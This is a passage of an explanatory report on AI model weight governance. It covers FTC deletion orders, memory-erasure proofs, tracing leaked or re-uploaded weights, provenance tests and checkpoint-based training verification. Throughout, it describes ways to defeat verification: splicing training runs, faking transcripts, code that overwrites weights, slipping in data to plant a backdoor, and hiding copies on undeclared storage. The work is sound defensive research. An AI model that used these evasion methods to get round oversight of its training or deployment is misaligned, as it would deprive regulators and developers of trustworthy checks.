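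That case concerned Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever. The FTC alleged that the company misled users about face recognition and kept photos after promising to delete them. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* required Everalbum to delete, within 90 days, any models or algorithms it had developed "in whole or in part" from its users' biometric information. The company also had to confirm the deletion in a written statement sworn under penalty of perjury and file a sworn compliance report after one year.

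The order let Everalbum keep material that the law required it to preserve, including evidence for pending litigation. If it did, it had to describe what it was keeping and why, then confirm deletion in another sworn statement within 30 days of the duty ending. A deletion order and a duty to preserve evidence can therefore apply to the same model, and a registry needs to record which one currently takes precedence.

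The FTC (2021) made the order final in May and promised a privacy group that it would publish the compliance report. The published version covers the deletion in one sentence. Everalbum, by then renamed Paravision, reported that it had submitted its sworn statements on time. That part of the report does not list the models or explain how the company deleted them. The order allowed the FTC to demand further records and interview willing employees, but the published report does not show whether it did so.

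The FTC used the same remedy in 2022 against WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo. According to the Justice Department, the companies had marketed a weight management service to children as young as eight and illegally collected their data. They agreed to pay $1.5 million and delete any models or algorithms developed from that data. *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Childrens Personal Information* (2022) reports that they again had 90 days and had to submit a statement. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022) describes the statement as sworn under penalty of perjury.

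A sworn statement that a model has been deleted discourages lying, because the person who signs it risks prosecution. It does much less to prevent honest mistakes, such as overlooking a snapshot. A stronger order would require the company to submit a list of copies with their hashes before deleting them, and to have an independent auditor scan its storage afterwards.

Because of the words "in whole or in part", a small unlawful dataset could force a developer to delete a finished large language model, all its derivatives and every checkpoint saved after the data entered the training run. If the data entered just after checkpoint 150 of 200, the developer could keep the first 150 and repeat only the last quarter of the training. But developers often shuffle data from many sources throughout a run, so they might have to delete even the earliest checkpoint. Either way, the developer would need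 the registry's record of each model's parents and a log of when each dataset entered training.

Deletion has since fallen out of favour as a remedy. On 30 March 2026 Commissioner Mark Meador described deleting data and algorithms as among "the more extreme measures" (Hughes and Whitford, 2026, *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*). He added that no option had been ruled out but that a remedy had to solve the problem. The same day, the FTC announced a settlement with OkCupid and Match Group Americas that did not require deletion. Its $10 million settlement with Disney did not require it either. The FTC can still seek deletion, but Meador's remarks suggest that it will do so less often than under its former chair, Lina Khan.

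### Proofs of erasure

Computer scientists have developed a way to test whether a device has erased its memory without trusting the device's report. The verifier makes the device fill its whole memory with new data, so that no room is left for the old data, and then asks questions that the device can answer only if it has stored the new data.

*Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) compares seven such protocols. In the oldest, which Perito and Tsudik published in 2010, the verifier sends random data as large as the device's memory. The device has to reply with a hash of the data, using the last bits to arrive as the secret key, so it must store everything before it can begin the calculation. If it secretly kept k bits of old data, it would have no room for k bits of the new data. Random data can't be compressed, so the device would have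 to guess the missing bits, with about a 2^−k chance of being right. For one kilobyte, k is 8,192. This reasoning is only a sketch, and the protocol's published security proof is also informal.

Other protocols send much less data. The verifier supplies a short random value, and the device uses it to calculate a long table in which each entry depends on earlier ones. The verifier then asks for random entries. A device that stored the table can answer immediately, but one that discarded part of it to keep old data has to recalculate the missing entries and replies too late.

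A device could also cheat by getting another computer to store the data for it. Four of the protocols assume that the device is isolated during the test. The other three measure how long the device takes to reply in many short exchanges, because answers from a distant computer would arrive too late. With 71 exchanges, a device that has not erased 90 percent of the memory has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing.

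Gil-Pons and colleagues ran the protocols on three small microcontrollers, the kind of chip found in household gadgets. A laptop about one metre away acted as the verifier over Bluetooth. They erased 2 kilobytes (KB) on two of the chips and up to 8 KB on the third. With the fastest available hash function, the tests took between 1.3 and 31.1 seconds. The table shows the results for 8 KB.

| Protocol | Sends data as large as the memory? | Share of memory provably erased | Formal security proof? | Resists outside help? | Seconds |
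|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KK | No | 1/32 | Yes | No | 1.3 |
| DFKP | No | All | Yes | No | 1.9 |
| PoSE-light | No | 90% | Yes | Yes | 7.2 |
| PoSE-graph | No | 90% | Yes | Yes | 8.7 |
| PT (Perito and Tsudik) | Yes | All | No | No | 23.2 |
| KL | Yes | All | No | No | 23.3 |
| PoSE-random | Yes | 90% | Yes | Yes | 29.7 |

No method was best in every setting. On the other two chips, which had a simpler Bluetooth connection, PT and KL were among the fastest. DFKP's calculation time grows with the square of the memory size, so it did well partly because the memory was so small. A 30 TB disk is nearly 4 billion times as large as 8 KB, so the same calculation would take about 10^19 times as many steps.

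Protocols that send all the data would scale better. Filling a 30 TB disk over a link of 10 gigabits per second takes under seven hours. But the 90 percent guarantee is too weak for model weights, because it could leave 3 TB of the disk untouched, enough for six 4-bit copies of a one-trillion-parameter model. A 99 percent guarantee would leave at most 0.3 TB, too little for one such copy, but the timed protocols would need hundreds of exchanges to provide it.

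Timing is also less informative in a data centre. A hard disk takes several milliseconds to find a random piece of data, while a server can often fetch data from a nearby machine's memory in a fraction of a millisecond. A fast reply therefore doesn't show that the data is on the disk under test. To rule out other sources, the verifier would have to disconnect the machine from all others and confirm its total storage, including spare cells and any undeclared drives. The holder would also have to move everything else off the disk before the test, and could move the weights at the same time.

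Gil-Pons and colleagues distinguish this kind of erasure from permanent destruction, which has to withstand forensic examination of the hardware. Their protocols are meant to remove malicious software from cheap devices. A developer would still need to purge or shred a disk that held valuable weights.

Even a perfect proof of deletion covers only the device tested. A developer could copy the weights to an undeclared disk the day before and still pass the test on every declared device.

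## Tracing copies held outside the developer

A developer can scan its own storage, but to find copies elsewhere it has to rely on contracts, public download sites and its ability to recognise its model. Its options for dealing with an outside copy depend mostly on how the holder got it. The developer can enforce its signed agreement with a cloud partner, but it has no agreement with a thief. People who download published weights usually have a licence to keep them.

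### Partners, customers and evaluators

The developer's ledger lists the copies it has sent out, but the developer depends on recipients to report any further copies they make.

A developer may see little of how its model is used after delivery, as a recent lawsuit shows. Anthropic supplied versions of Claude to the US Department of Defense. In early 2026 the department designated the company a supply chain risk, partly because it believed Anthropic had backdoor access to its deployed models. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), it was undisputed that Anthropic had no such access. Anthropic provided the model to the department or a main contractor, and after deployment the company could not access, alter or shut down the model, see the department's prompts, or enforce its usage policy by technical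 means.

Anthropic could therefore record which version it had delivered, but not count the copies that others made from it. The company can't patch a Claude model like ordinary software and has to replace it, so each update also leaves old weights that somebody must delete. The department and its cloud providers test each new model before approving it, and a version that fails could stay on their disks without ever entering service.

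On 5 March 2026 the department's chief information officer told its offices to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks within 180 days. Three weeks later the court blocked the government from carrying out the designation, and in August it ruled largely in Anthropic's favour. Even a completed removal might have missed backups, so a supply contract should require the customer to confirm that it has deleted each copy.

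A developer could keep more control by delivering encrypted weights that run only on hardware that needs a new key from the developer every month. If the developer stopped issuing keys, the copy would stop working, provided nobody had saved a decrypted version. Military customers would probably refuse, because the department said it feared that a supplier could switch off a model during an operation. A network isolated from the internet also couldn't receive the keys automatically. For such customers, deleting the copy in front of a witness is more realistic than disabling it remotely.

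Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) runs OpenAI's o3 model on Venado, a supercomputer on a classified network. On the forum LessWrong, van der Weij quotes a Vox article describing how an OpenAI representative arrived at the laboratory with armed security and the model's weights in locked metal briefcases. Such a delivery is easy to record, but Venado serves researchers from several national laboratories, and OpenAI would presumably need the government to tell it how many copies the network now holds.

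The registry needs only the dates of access for an evaluator who tests a model remotely. If the evaluator has to work with the weights directly, the developer can avoid creating an outside copy by providing access on its own machines. A government body that insists on testing at its own site should get the same contract as any other customer. It may have a legal duty to keep records, so it and the developer should agree before delivery whether that duty covers the weights.

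### Withdrawing an open model

A publisher has little time to recall a model's weights after releasing them. In April 2024, for example, Microsoft researchers released the language model WizardLM 2 and deleted it a few hours later, reportedly because they had missed a required test for toxic output. 404 Media reported that several people had already downloaded the model and uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face.

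Much the same happened in September 2025 with VibeVoice-Large, a Microsoft text-to-speech model. AEmotion Studio, which hosts copies of the VibeVoice models on its *vibevoice-models* page, dates Microsoft's removal to 5 September and traces its copy to one that another user had uploaded the day before. According to other community records, the backup came just after the removal. Either way, a replacement was available within about a day. Microsoft also removed the code for generating speech, which AEmotion Studio restored from a community version.

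VibeVoice-Large was public for about ten days before it was removed, and WizardLM 2 for only a few hours, yet copies of both remained in circulation. A publisher that discovers a problem on the day of release is therefore probably too late to recall the weights, though quick removal may still reduce the number of people who find them.

The publisher may also have no legal right to recall released copies. AEmotion Studio, which hosts a copy of Microsoft's VibeVoice weights, says the MIT licence still applies to the released weights. This is the host's view, not Microsoft's, but the licence lets anyone copy and redistribute the material and has no clause for withdrawing that permission. Under a stricter licence, a publisher could ask a website to remove copies that break the terms, but would first have to find them.

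After withdrawing a model, the publisher should leave the model's hashes online. Without them, people who find a re-uploaded copy can't easily check whether somebody has tampered with it.

### What studies of model hubs can count

Hugging Face, the largest public model hub, has grown too fast to track by hand. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) found 996,939 model repositories there in August 2024. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) covered 1.86 million models. These totals do not count copies, because one repository can hold the same weights in several formats, and two repositories can hold identical files.

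*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* arranges the models on the hub into family trees, linking each parent model to its derivatives. The links come from information on the hub, much of which uploaders supply. If an uploader names no parent for a derivative, it would look like the start of a new family.

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) is a study of models that people have altered so that they no longer refuse requests. The researchers searched Hugging Face with dozens of keywords and by going through the accounts of known producers, which gave them 17,727 candidate repositories published between January 2024 and March 2026. They then had GPT-5 sort these into categories:

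| Category | Repositories |
|---|---|
| Original altered models | 3,471 |
| Compressed versions of altered models | 8,164 |
| Merges with other models | 547 |
| Datasets | 178 |
| Unrelated search results | 5,367 |

That is an average of 2.4 compressed versions per original, but one producer raises it. Other people made about 1,800 compressed versions of its 192 originals, or more than nine each. Without that producer, the average is about 1.9. The numbers are approximate because GPT-5 classified each repository once, and nobody checked a sample by hand to measure its error rate.

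Three accounts published 52 percent of the compressed versions. A hub that wanted to limit the spread of these models would therefore achieve more by acting on a few redistributors than by pursuing the 1,055 producers, 61 percent of whom had published only one model. One of the three accounts, Triangle104, has since disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models, which included 936 compressed versions, or 11 percent of the total. 10a Labs argues, plausibly, that such models persist through copies in other accounts, but the researchers didn't measure how many of the 936 were still available. To find out, they would need the hashes of the lost files and a new search of Hugging Face and other hubs.

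The parent model was unclear for 6.3 percent of the repositories, mostly because someone had repackaged a model under a new name without saying where it came from. This figure doesn't include repositories that name the wrong parent.

Hub studies also cannot show how many people run a model. 10a Labs found 1,643 projects on GitHub that use or recommend altered models. Of these projects, 43 percent mention Ollama, a separate service for downloading and running models, and only 14 percent mention direct downloads from Hugging Face. Hubs can count downloads, but someone may download a file twice, or download it once and copy it to many machines. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* notes that use is harder to see when people run a model on their own hardware.

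### Leaked and stolen weights

In 2023, Meta gave approved researchers access to its LLaMA models, and somebody soon leaked the weights by posting them for anyone to download. Meta's list of approved researchers then no longer covered everyone who had a copy. Microsoft's later withdrawals of models show that weights can spread just as irreversibly without a leak, and redistributors on Hugging Face can quickly convert them into formats that run on ordinary computers.

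Criminals have also begun to target models that companies store on their own networks. Fortune (2026) reports that in July the security company Sysdig found a version of the Jadepuffer ransomware aimed specifically at trained models. Trained models are expensive to replace, and the owner may have no backup. Ransomware attackers usually lock files and demand payment, so the victim learns of the attack, unlike the victim of a quiet theft. But if the attackers also copied the weights, the victim can't check that they deleted the copy, even after paying.

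A court can order a known holder to delete stolen weights, and police can seize a disk, but neither step removes copies the holder has already passed to others. The developer should record the incident, the hashes of the stolen weights, and every copy it later finds.

Hashes may not show where a leak came from. If five partners received identical files, a matching hash identifies the model but not which partner's copy leaked. The developer could make tiny, harmless changes to the weights before each delivery so that every partner's copy has its own hash. The registry would need to record that these copies are versions of one model.

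### Testing the weights

If the developer obtains a suspicious file, a hash will identify only an exact copy, so it needs a different method for derivatives.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) presents a test of whether two models share an origin. Before training, developers set a network's weights to random numbers. If two developers do this separately, weights in the same positions in the two models should not match in detail. Fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) usually leaves most weights close to their previous values, so a derivative still resembles its parent.

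The test measures how similar the two models are. It then repeats the measurement with altered copies of one model, which would have been equally likely to arise if the models were independent. For example, a network contains many interchangeable units, and software can reorder them without changing the model's answers. For related models, the original order should give a much better match than the reordered copies. If b of the m altered copies match at least as well as the original, then

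p = (1 + b) / (1 + m).

If none of 999 altered copies matches as well, p is 1/1,000. An investigator who accepts only matches with p ≤ 0.001 has a false-positive rate of at most 0.1 percent when testing independent models, whatever data the models learned from.

The researchers tried the method on 21 models with published weights, which form 210 pairs, and identified every related pair. The tests still worked when one model had been fine-tuned at length. But the guarantee on false positives depends on assumptions about the models' architecture and training. The researchers offer another test for cases that break these assumptions, including changes of architecture and deliberate attempts to hide a model's origin. It doesn't give exact p-values, but it reliably separated related from unrelated models in experiments. It can also identify which parts of two models share an origin, which should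 help with pruned models (those with some units or layers removed).

Lower precision should be a smaller obstacle. If weights follow a bell curve and are rounded to 16 evenly spaced values, as in a simple 4-bit format, the rounded weights have a correlation of about 0.99 with the originals. By comparison, two independent blocks of 10,000 weights typically have a correlation within about 0.01 of zero.

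A match shows a shared origin but does not prove theft. If two companies each fine-tune the same published Llama model, their products will match, although neither company took anything from the other. To prove that one copied the other's derivative, an investigator would have to show that the two products share changes that the published model lacks. The developer's saved checkpoints and training logs would help establish which product came first.

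### Testing the answers

When a suspected copy runs behind an online service, the developer usually can't get the model file and has to compare answers instead. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method that requires only prompting the suspected copy and a possible parent, then testing statistically whether their outputs are similar. The method is meant for copies that have been lightly changed, for example by fine-tuning. A large company could also use it internally to find out whether a product team has built on a model without recording it.

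A more recent method, *Stemma* (2026), uses more information about the developer's own model. It builds a fingerprint from the scores this model gives each possible next token, then needs only ordinary text replies from the suspect model. Two models count as related if they are identical or one derives from the other, even if the services running them use different settings. Similar architecture, training or performance is not enough. The method allows for ordinary changes to a model, but assumes that nobody has adapted the model or its interface to evade the test. A negative result is therefore weak evidence that the models are unrelated if the service has a reason to hide its model's origin.

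Comparing answers is less conclusive because unrelated models often agree. Suppose two unrelated models typically choose the same next word for half of all test prompts. Over 1,000 prompts, chance usually moves that share by about 1.6 percentage points, so it is unlikely to explain agreement on 60 percent. But two unrelated models might agree that often if they learned from much the same text. Sending more prompts doesn't remove the effect of shared training text, so the tester has to compare the suspect with many unrelated models, including some with similar training.

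The developer should measure both kinds of error before it relies on such a test. It can make fine-tuned, pruned and 4-bit versions of its own model and count how many the test misses. To measure false positives, it needs a large set of models known to be unrelated. Even if the test finds no false matches among 300 of them, its true false-positive rate could still be about 1 percent.

A service can correctly match a developer's model without holding a copy of it. 10a Labs found that Venice.ai, a company that sells access to 144 models, offers Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 alongside models that don't refuse requests. A test of its Claude service should match Claude, probably because Venice.ai passes requests to Anthropic or one of its cloud partners. A developer should check its customer accounts for that traffic before accusing a service of holding stolen weights.

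### False matches in a large search

A test that works well on one suspected copy can return mostly false matches when used to search a whole model hub. Suppose a developer tests 100,050 models, of which 50 derive from its own. If the test detects 90 percent of derivatives and wrongly flags 1 percent of unrelated models, it will flag 45 derivatives and 1,000 unrelated models, so only about 4 percent of the flagged models will be real matches.

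In general, if there are D derivatives and U unrelated models, and the test flags a share s of the derivatives and a share f of the unrelated models, the proportion of flags that are correct is

D × s / (D × s + U × f).

The table shows two ways to improve the result.

| Method | Derivatives flagged | Unrelated models flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test, 1% false positives | 45 | 1,000 | 4% |
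| A second, equally accurate test of everything flagged | About 41 | 10 | About 80% |
| One test, 0.001% false positives | 45 | 1 | 98% |

The second row assumes that the two tests make unrelated mistakes. Two tests that both compare answers may make the same mistake when models have similar training data, so the second test should examine the weights, which anyone can download from a public hub. The last row assumes that the stricter test still detects 90 percent of derivatives. Confirming such a low false-positive rate by trial would require about 300,000 unrelated models. A weight test with exact p-values doesn't need that trial if its assumptions hold, but it needs at least 99,999 altered copies for each comparison, or a mathematical shortcut.

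False matches also tend to come in groups, because if an unrelated model resembles the developer's, its compressed and fine-tuned versions probably will too. Investigators should therefore sort the flagged models into families and start with one member of each.

The same 1 percent error rate matters much less when there is already good reason to suspect a particular model. If other evidence makes the model 50 percent likely to be a derivative, a positive result raises that probability to about 99 percent. The developer should therefore record why it tested each model, because a match from a search of the whole hub is far weaker evidence than a match for a model it already suspected from access logs.

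### Recording outside copies

The registry should separate copies with a known holder from those that the developer can only recognise when it finds them.

| Holder | What the developer can record | Can it require deletion? |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud partner or on-premises customer | Every delivery, plus any further copies the holder reports | Yes, if the contract provides for it, but proof comes from the holder |
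| Evaluator or government with temporary access | Dates of access and any weights delivered | Yes, if the agreement provides for it; remote access leaves no weights to delete |
| People who downloaded published weights | The release and the public repositories it finds | Usually not, though a hub may remove a repository |
| Thieves and people who receive leaked weights | The incident and the copies it finds | A court can order known holders to delete, but others keep their copies |

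For published or leaked weights, the registry should list the copies the developer has found and mark the total as unknown. Even after every known copy of a leaked model has been deleted, the developer should assume that somebody still has one.

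## Using saved checkpoints to verify how a model was trained

An outsider can't tell from a model's finished weights alone which data and code the developer used to train it, or how much computing power the training took. Saved checkpoints can help, because a verifier can repeat the training between two of them and check whether it leads from the first to the second. A regulator might need this to find out whether a run stayed below 10^26 operations, or a court might need it to find out whether a developer trained a new model on data it had promised to delete.

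### Re-running part of a training run

Repeating a whole run would cost as much as the original, so the verifier repeats only some segments, each running from one checkpoint to the next. Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed this in 2021 so that developers could prove they had trained a model themselves. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, adapted it to checking whether developers follow rules on large training runs. The procedure has these steps:

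1. The developer keeps a training transcript, which contains the code and settings, the random seed, the exact order of the training data, and the checkpoints.
2. It hashes each item and gives the hashes to the verifier, which commits it to that version.
3. The verifier picks segments, partly at random.
4. The developer loads the checkpoints, data and code for those segments onto machines that both sides trust. The machines confirm that everything matches the hashes.
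5. The machines repeat the training in each segment and compare the resulting weights with the reported ones.
6. They tell the verifier only whether the segments passed.

The developer must commit to the hashes before it learns which segments the verifier will check. Otherwise, it could fake all the segments that won't be checked. The developer can combine the hashes into a tree by hashing them in pairs until a single hash remains. *SciCheck* (2026), a method for spot-checking training, uses such trees. With 200 checkpoints, the developer can prove that one of them belongs to the tree by supplying at most eight other hashes, without revealing the other checkpoints.

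The checkpoint at the start of a segment must contain everything needed to resume training, which takes 14 TB of storage for a one-trillion-parameter model, while the checkpoint at the end needs to contain only the weights.

An honest re-run rarely gives exactly the same weights, because computers round after each addition and the order of additions can vary. Suppose a machine keeps three digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 twice gives 100, but adding the two 0.4s first and then 100 gives 101. Badash, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, note that results can differ even on the same hardware if it schedules the work differently. The verifier therefore measures the error relative to how far the weights moved:

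error = ‖re-run end − reported end‖ / ‖re-run end − start‖,

where ‖ ‖ is the distance between two sets of weights. Suppose the weights move 100 units in a segment and honest re-runs end up to 2 units away from the reported result. Their error is at most 0.02. The verifier might accept anything below 0.04 and reject a segment that ends 10 units away.

In *SciCheck*, the verifier sets this tolerance by re-running segments of its own training and adding a margin to the largest error it finds. A wide tolerance lets a cheater hide small changes, while a narrow one causes honest developers to fail the check. *TAO* (2025), a method for verifying a neural network's outputs, sets a separate limit for each operation instead of requiring an exact match.

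### Snapshots logged by chips

A transcript may describe a plausible training run that differs from what the developer's chips did. Shavit proposes linking the transcript to the chips' activity through their firmware, the built-in software that controls them. At random moments, the firmware would briefly pause a chip and copy the weights in its memory to the developer's storage. A large model is spread over many chips, so each snapshot contains only part of it, called a shard. The chip would keep the shard's hash or send a signed copy to a server the verifier trusts.

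The timing has to be random because a developer that knew the schedule could swap in fake weights just before each snapshot. Inspectors would later pick chips at random, check their serial numbers, look for tampering and read the hashes. For each hash, the developer would have to produce the saved shard and a training transcript that leads to it. The hash proves that the shard is the one the chip logged, and re-running the transcript only has to produce weights close to those in the shard.

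Shavit calculates how many chips inspectors would need to check for a 90 percent chance of catching a large training run within 30 days of its end. The calculation assumes that each chip logs a snapshot every ten days on average and that training takes a year. If a developer has 100,000 Nvidia H100s, inspectors would need to check about 60 chips a year to catch a run of 1.3 × 10^26 operations. They would need to check about 24,000 a year to catch a run the size of GPT-3, about 3 × 10^23 operations, so the method suits rules on the largest runs.

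Several problems remain unsolved. The firmware has to find the weights in memory, but developers' programs store them in different places. Many chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, and Shavit knows of no straightforward way to distinguish that work from training, so some chips would have to be exempt at first. Many chips already in use lack the necessary security features.

Logging also gives the developer more copies to protect. A thief who collected enough shards might assemble a working model, even if the shards came from slightly different moments in training. The registry should therefore list the store of shards, and the developer should delete each shard once the verifier has finished with it.

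### How many segments to check

Suppose a transcript has 200 segments and the developer has misreported 10 of them. Re-running 10 randomly chosen segments takes 5 percent of the training compute and gives the verifier about a 40 percent chance of catching at least one misreported segment, by the same sampling formula as for storage volumes. Re-running 50 raises the chance to about 95 percent but takes 25 percent of the training compute. If the training run cost $200 million, re-running 10 segments would cost $10 million and re-running 50 would cost $50 million.

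| Misreported segments out of 200 | Chance of catching one in 10 re-runs | Chance of catching one in 50 re-runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 25% |
| 10 | About 40% | About 95% |
| 50 | About 95% | Over 99.9% |

These figures assume that the re-run always exposes a misreported segment, which may be untrue if the hidden change is small.

The trusted machines also need a lot of computing power. If the run used 5 × 10^25 operations and an H100 sustains 4 × 10^14 per second, 1,000 H100s would need about 72 days to re-run 10 segments and about a year for 50. Holding one 14 TB training state in memory takes at least 175 H100s. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) suggest reducing this load by having the developer repeat a chosen segment on its own chips and save checkpoints at shorter intervals. The verifier would then check the shorter stretches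 between those checkpoints. Nobody has shown how well this works against a determined cheater.

Re-running random segments is least useful against a cheater who needs to fake only one. A developer could train a model on forbidden data, then report the start of a run on permitted data followed by the end of the forbidden run. Every segment would be genuine except the one at the join, so 10 random re-runs would miss the fraud 95 percent of the time. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that had not been peer reviewed, concludes that testing every segment with methods that need little computation is a better defence.

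### Cheap tests for faked transcripts

Choi and colleagues developed several such tests. One uses the fact that a model briefly remembers the data it has just seen. The verifier calculates

memorisation = average loss on held-out data − loss on the example,

where loss measures how badly the model predicts a piece of text, and the developer never trained on the held-out data. If the developer really trained on an example during a segment, memorisation should jump between the checkpoints before and after it. The verifier can test this by running the model on about 1 percent of the data.

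A variant estimates how much of the claimed data the developer may have skipped. The verifier finds the threshold that 10 percent of the jumps for held-out examples fall below. Skipped examples should behave like held-out ones, so about 10 percent of them should fall below it too. If only 1 percent of all the claimed examples do, the developer probably skipped at most 1/10 of them.

The researchers also want to prevent developers from choosing convenient starting weights or arranging the data to steer a run towards a particular result. They calculate the random seed from hashes of the whole dataset, plus a small number the developer may choose. The seed determines both the starting weights and the order of the data, so changing one character in the dataset changes both completely. The developer therefore can't design the data around the starting weights, because it can't know them until the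 dataset is final.

Choi and colleagues tested four attacks on GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million parameters. They trained it on about 8.8 billion tokens and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, which divided the training run into 18 segments.

| Attack | What the developer does | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Gluing | Joins parts of two training runs | An abrupt change in the weights, and no memory of data from before the join |
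| Interpolation | Invents checkpoints to smooth over the join | The invented checkpoints had not memorised the data claimed for them |
| Data addition | Trains on extra data without reporting it | An unusually large change in the weights, which re-running the segment confirmed |
| Data subtraction | Claims to have used more data than it did | Too few of the claimed examples showed a jump in memorisation, even when only 5 percent were missing |

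In the data addition tests, the researchers added 50 percent more text of the same kind to one segment, or 5 percent of a different kind, taken from the code-sharing site GitHub. The memorisation test missed both because the verifier can't test data it doesn't know about. The verifier could notice the larger change in the weights, but a cheater could hide this by replacing some declared data with the extra data. The subtraction test might then reveal the missing data.

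The new tests use only 1.3 percent of the original training compute. The verifier measures the loss on four samples, each equal to 1 percent of the data, and running a model on an example takes about a third as much compute as training on it, so the total is 4 × 1% × 1/3. This excludes re-running, and 10 re-runs out of 200 would raise the total in the example to 6.3 percent.

A developer could still add a modest amount of data to a few segments without being detected, which might be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. It could also edit the weights slightly, or temporarily use a lower learning rate than it reports so that its changes look smaller. The memory effect was clearer in larger models, up to one billion parameters, but seemed weaker near the end of training. Choi and colleagues describe the tests as a first proposal, with no proof of security.

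Baker and colleagues add that the declared code could itself be deceptive, a threat the GPT-2 experiments did not include. For example, the code could read precomputed weights hidden in the "training data" and write them over the model's weights. A re-run would produce the same weights and pass the check. The verifier therefore also has to check that the code does ordinary training, and Baker and colleagues list tests for deceptive code and data among the open research problems.

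### Feasibility and newer work

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart rate a registry of training transcripts as highly feasible and estimate that it would take less than a year to develop. They give on-chip weight logging and partial re-running a medium rating and estimate one to five years for each. They give the same rating to proving that a transcript is the only feasible one that leads to the logged weights, and estimate one to three years, but warn that such a proof may be impossible. They estimate one to six years for a data centre that both sides trust.

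These estimates date from November 2024, so developers should already be able to keep transcripts. In 2026, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* of the report still described secure chips and trusted computing infrastructure as targets for research.

The clearest recent progress on rounding errors comes from *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026), which reproduced the calculations of running language models down to the last bit. With exact results, a cheater can't hide small changes within a tolerance. The method emulates several types of Nvidia chip in software, so the auditor doesn't need the same hardware and the developer doesn't have to slow its systems down. However, the auditor needs detailed information about the original calculation, and the software must avoid certain operations whose order can't be controlled. Cankaya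 also demonstrated the method only for running models, and training involves the further steps of calculating gradients and exchanging them between chips.

Other researchers propose checking training while it happens. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes a protocol for training with privacy protections in which an ordinary chip does most of the computation. A trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a processor that outsiders can authenticate, secretly chooses some steps and repeats them. If the two results for a step differ by more than the tolerance, it stops the training. It also tracks the small deviations it lets through, so a cheater can't accumulate an unlimited number of them. The environment must store the model's weights and optimizer state, which would be difficult for a model with a trillion parameters.

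None of this work shows an outside verifier re-running segments of a frontier model's training. The GPT-2 experiments remain useful evidence about particular attacks, but the model they used had about 1/8,000 as many parameters as the one in the example.

### What a transcript leaves out

A correct transcript covers only the run that the developer declared. It could also have trained another model on other chips, or used the final checkpoint to train a version that doesn't refuse requests. To rule out undeclared training, a verifier also needs compute accounting, which compares declared work with the capacity of all known chips. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) studies one possible input to this accounting, a check of whether the electric current a chip draws matches the work its operator declared. Even with a complete list of training runs, the verifier wouldn't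 know how many copies of each checkpoint exist.

A developer could also split a forbidden run into several permitted ones by starting each from the weights where the last ended. Requiring random starting weights prevents this for new models, but fine-tuning legitimately begins from an existing model. A fine-tuned model's transcript should therefore include the parent's hash and link to the parent's transcript. The verifier can then add up the computation used across the whole chain and check whether the registry's parent field is correct.

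Trusted machines are a serious security risk because they receive the weights, code and data together. Shavit suggests using a cluster with no outside connection or permanent storage, overseen by both sides or run by a trusted third party. Each type of training chip might need its own cluster. Scher and Thiergart note that governments may consider code and weights among their most sensitive secrets. A rival that compromised the cluster could steal a model.

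Reinforcement learning is harder to verify because the model generates much of its training data as it learns. The developer can't commit to a dataset that doesn't exist yet, so Choi and colleagues exclude this kind of training from their protocol. If the model also uses live tools, such as a web browser, repeating an action later may give a different result because the page has changed.

The developer can record every tool response and commit to each batch of data before training on it. The verifier could then repeat the weight updates from the recording, and exact methods like Cankaya's might help confirm that the declared checkpoint produced the model's replies. But neither check would prove that the tool responses were genuine, so a cheater could invent responses that push the weights in a chosen direction. Baker and colleagues think checking how the developer generated the data may address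 this, but they don't offer a tested method.

### Keeping evidence without keeping every copy

Verification is easier if the developer keeps many checkpoints, but each one is another copy that somebody could steal. In the example, the verifier needs 200 resumable checkpoints, or 2.8 PB without backups. The last few are worth nearly as much to a thief as the finished model. If a treaty required developers to keep transcripts for ten years, as the EU's Code of Practice does for model documentation, the developer would have to protect all 200 checkpoints for that long.

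Keeping only hashes removes this risk but leaves too little evidence. The 200 hashes total 6.4 kilobytes and would expose a checkpoint that the developer altered later, but a verifier can't resume training from a hash. The verifier would have to repeat the training from the beginning, and rounding differences would probably prevent the results from matching the hashes. If training becomes exactly reproducible, a developer could keep a few checkpoints, recreate the others when necessary and check them against their hashes.

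A developer could also keep only every tenth checkpoint, which reduces the storage to 280 TB. Each segment is then ten times as long, so a single re-run uses up the 5 percent budget. If the developer puts all 10 misreported segments next to each other, they may fall within one long segment, which the verifier has only a 5 percent chance of choosing. With the full set of checkpoints, the same budget gives a 40 percent chance wherever the misreported segments are. Longer segments also let more rounding error accumulate, which makes small changes harder to detect.

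It is better to let the verifier choose which checkpoints to keep. The developer commits to all 200, the verifier draws 10 segments, and the developer deletes everything those segments don't need. Each segment requires a 14 TB starting checkpoint and 4 TB for the final weights at 32 bits, so the 10 segments take up at most 180 TB. Keeping 50 segments would take up to 900 TB.

The verifier can also draw segments during training. *SciCheck* does this after each epoch, a full pass through the training data. Large language models may be trained for only about one epoch, so their developers would need to commit more often. Once the verifier has checked a batch, the developer can delete the checkpoints it no longer needs. It then has to protect checkpoints for weeks instead of years, but the trusted machines have to be ready before training begins.

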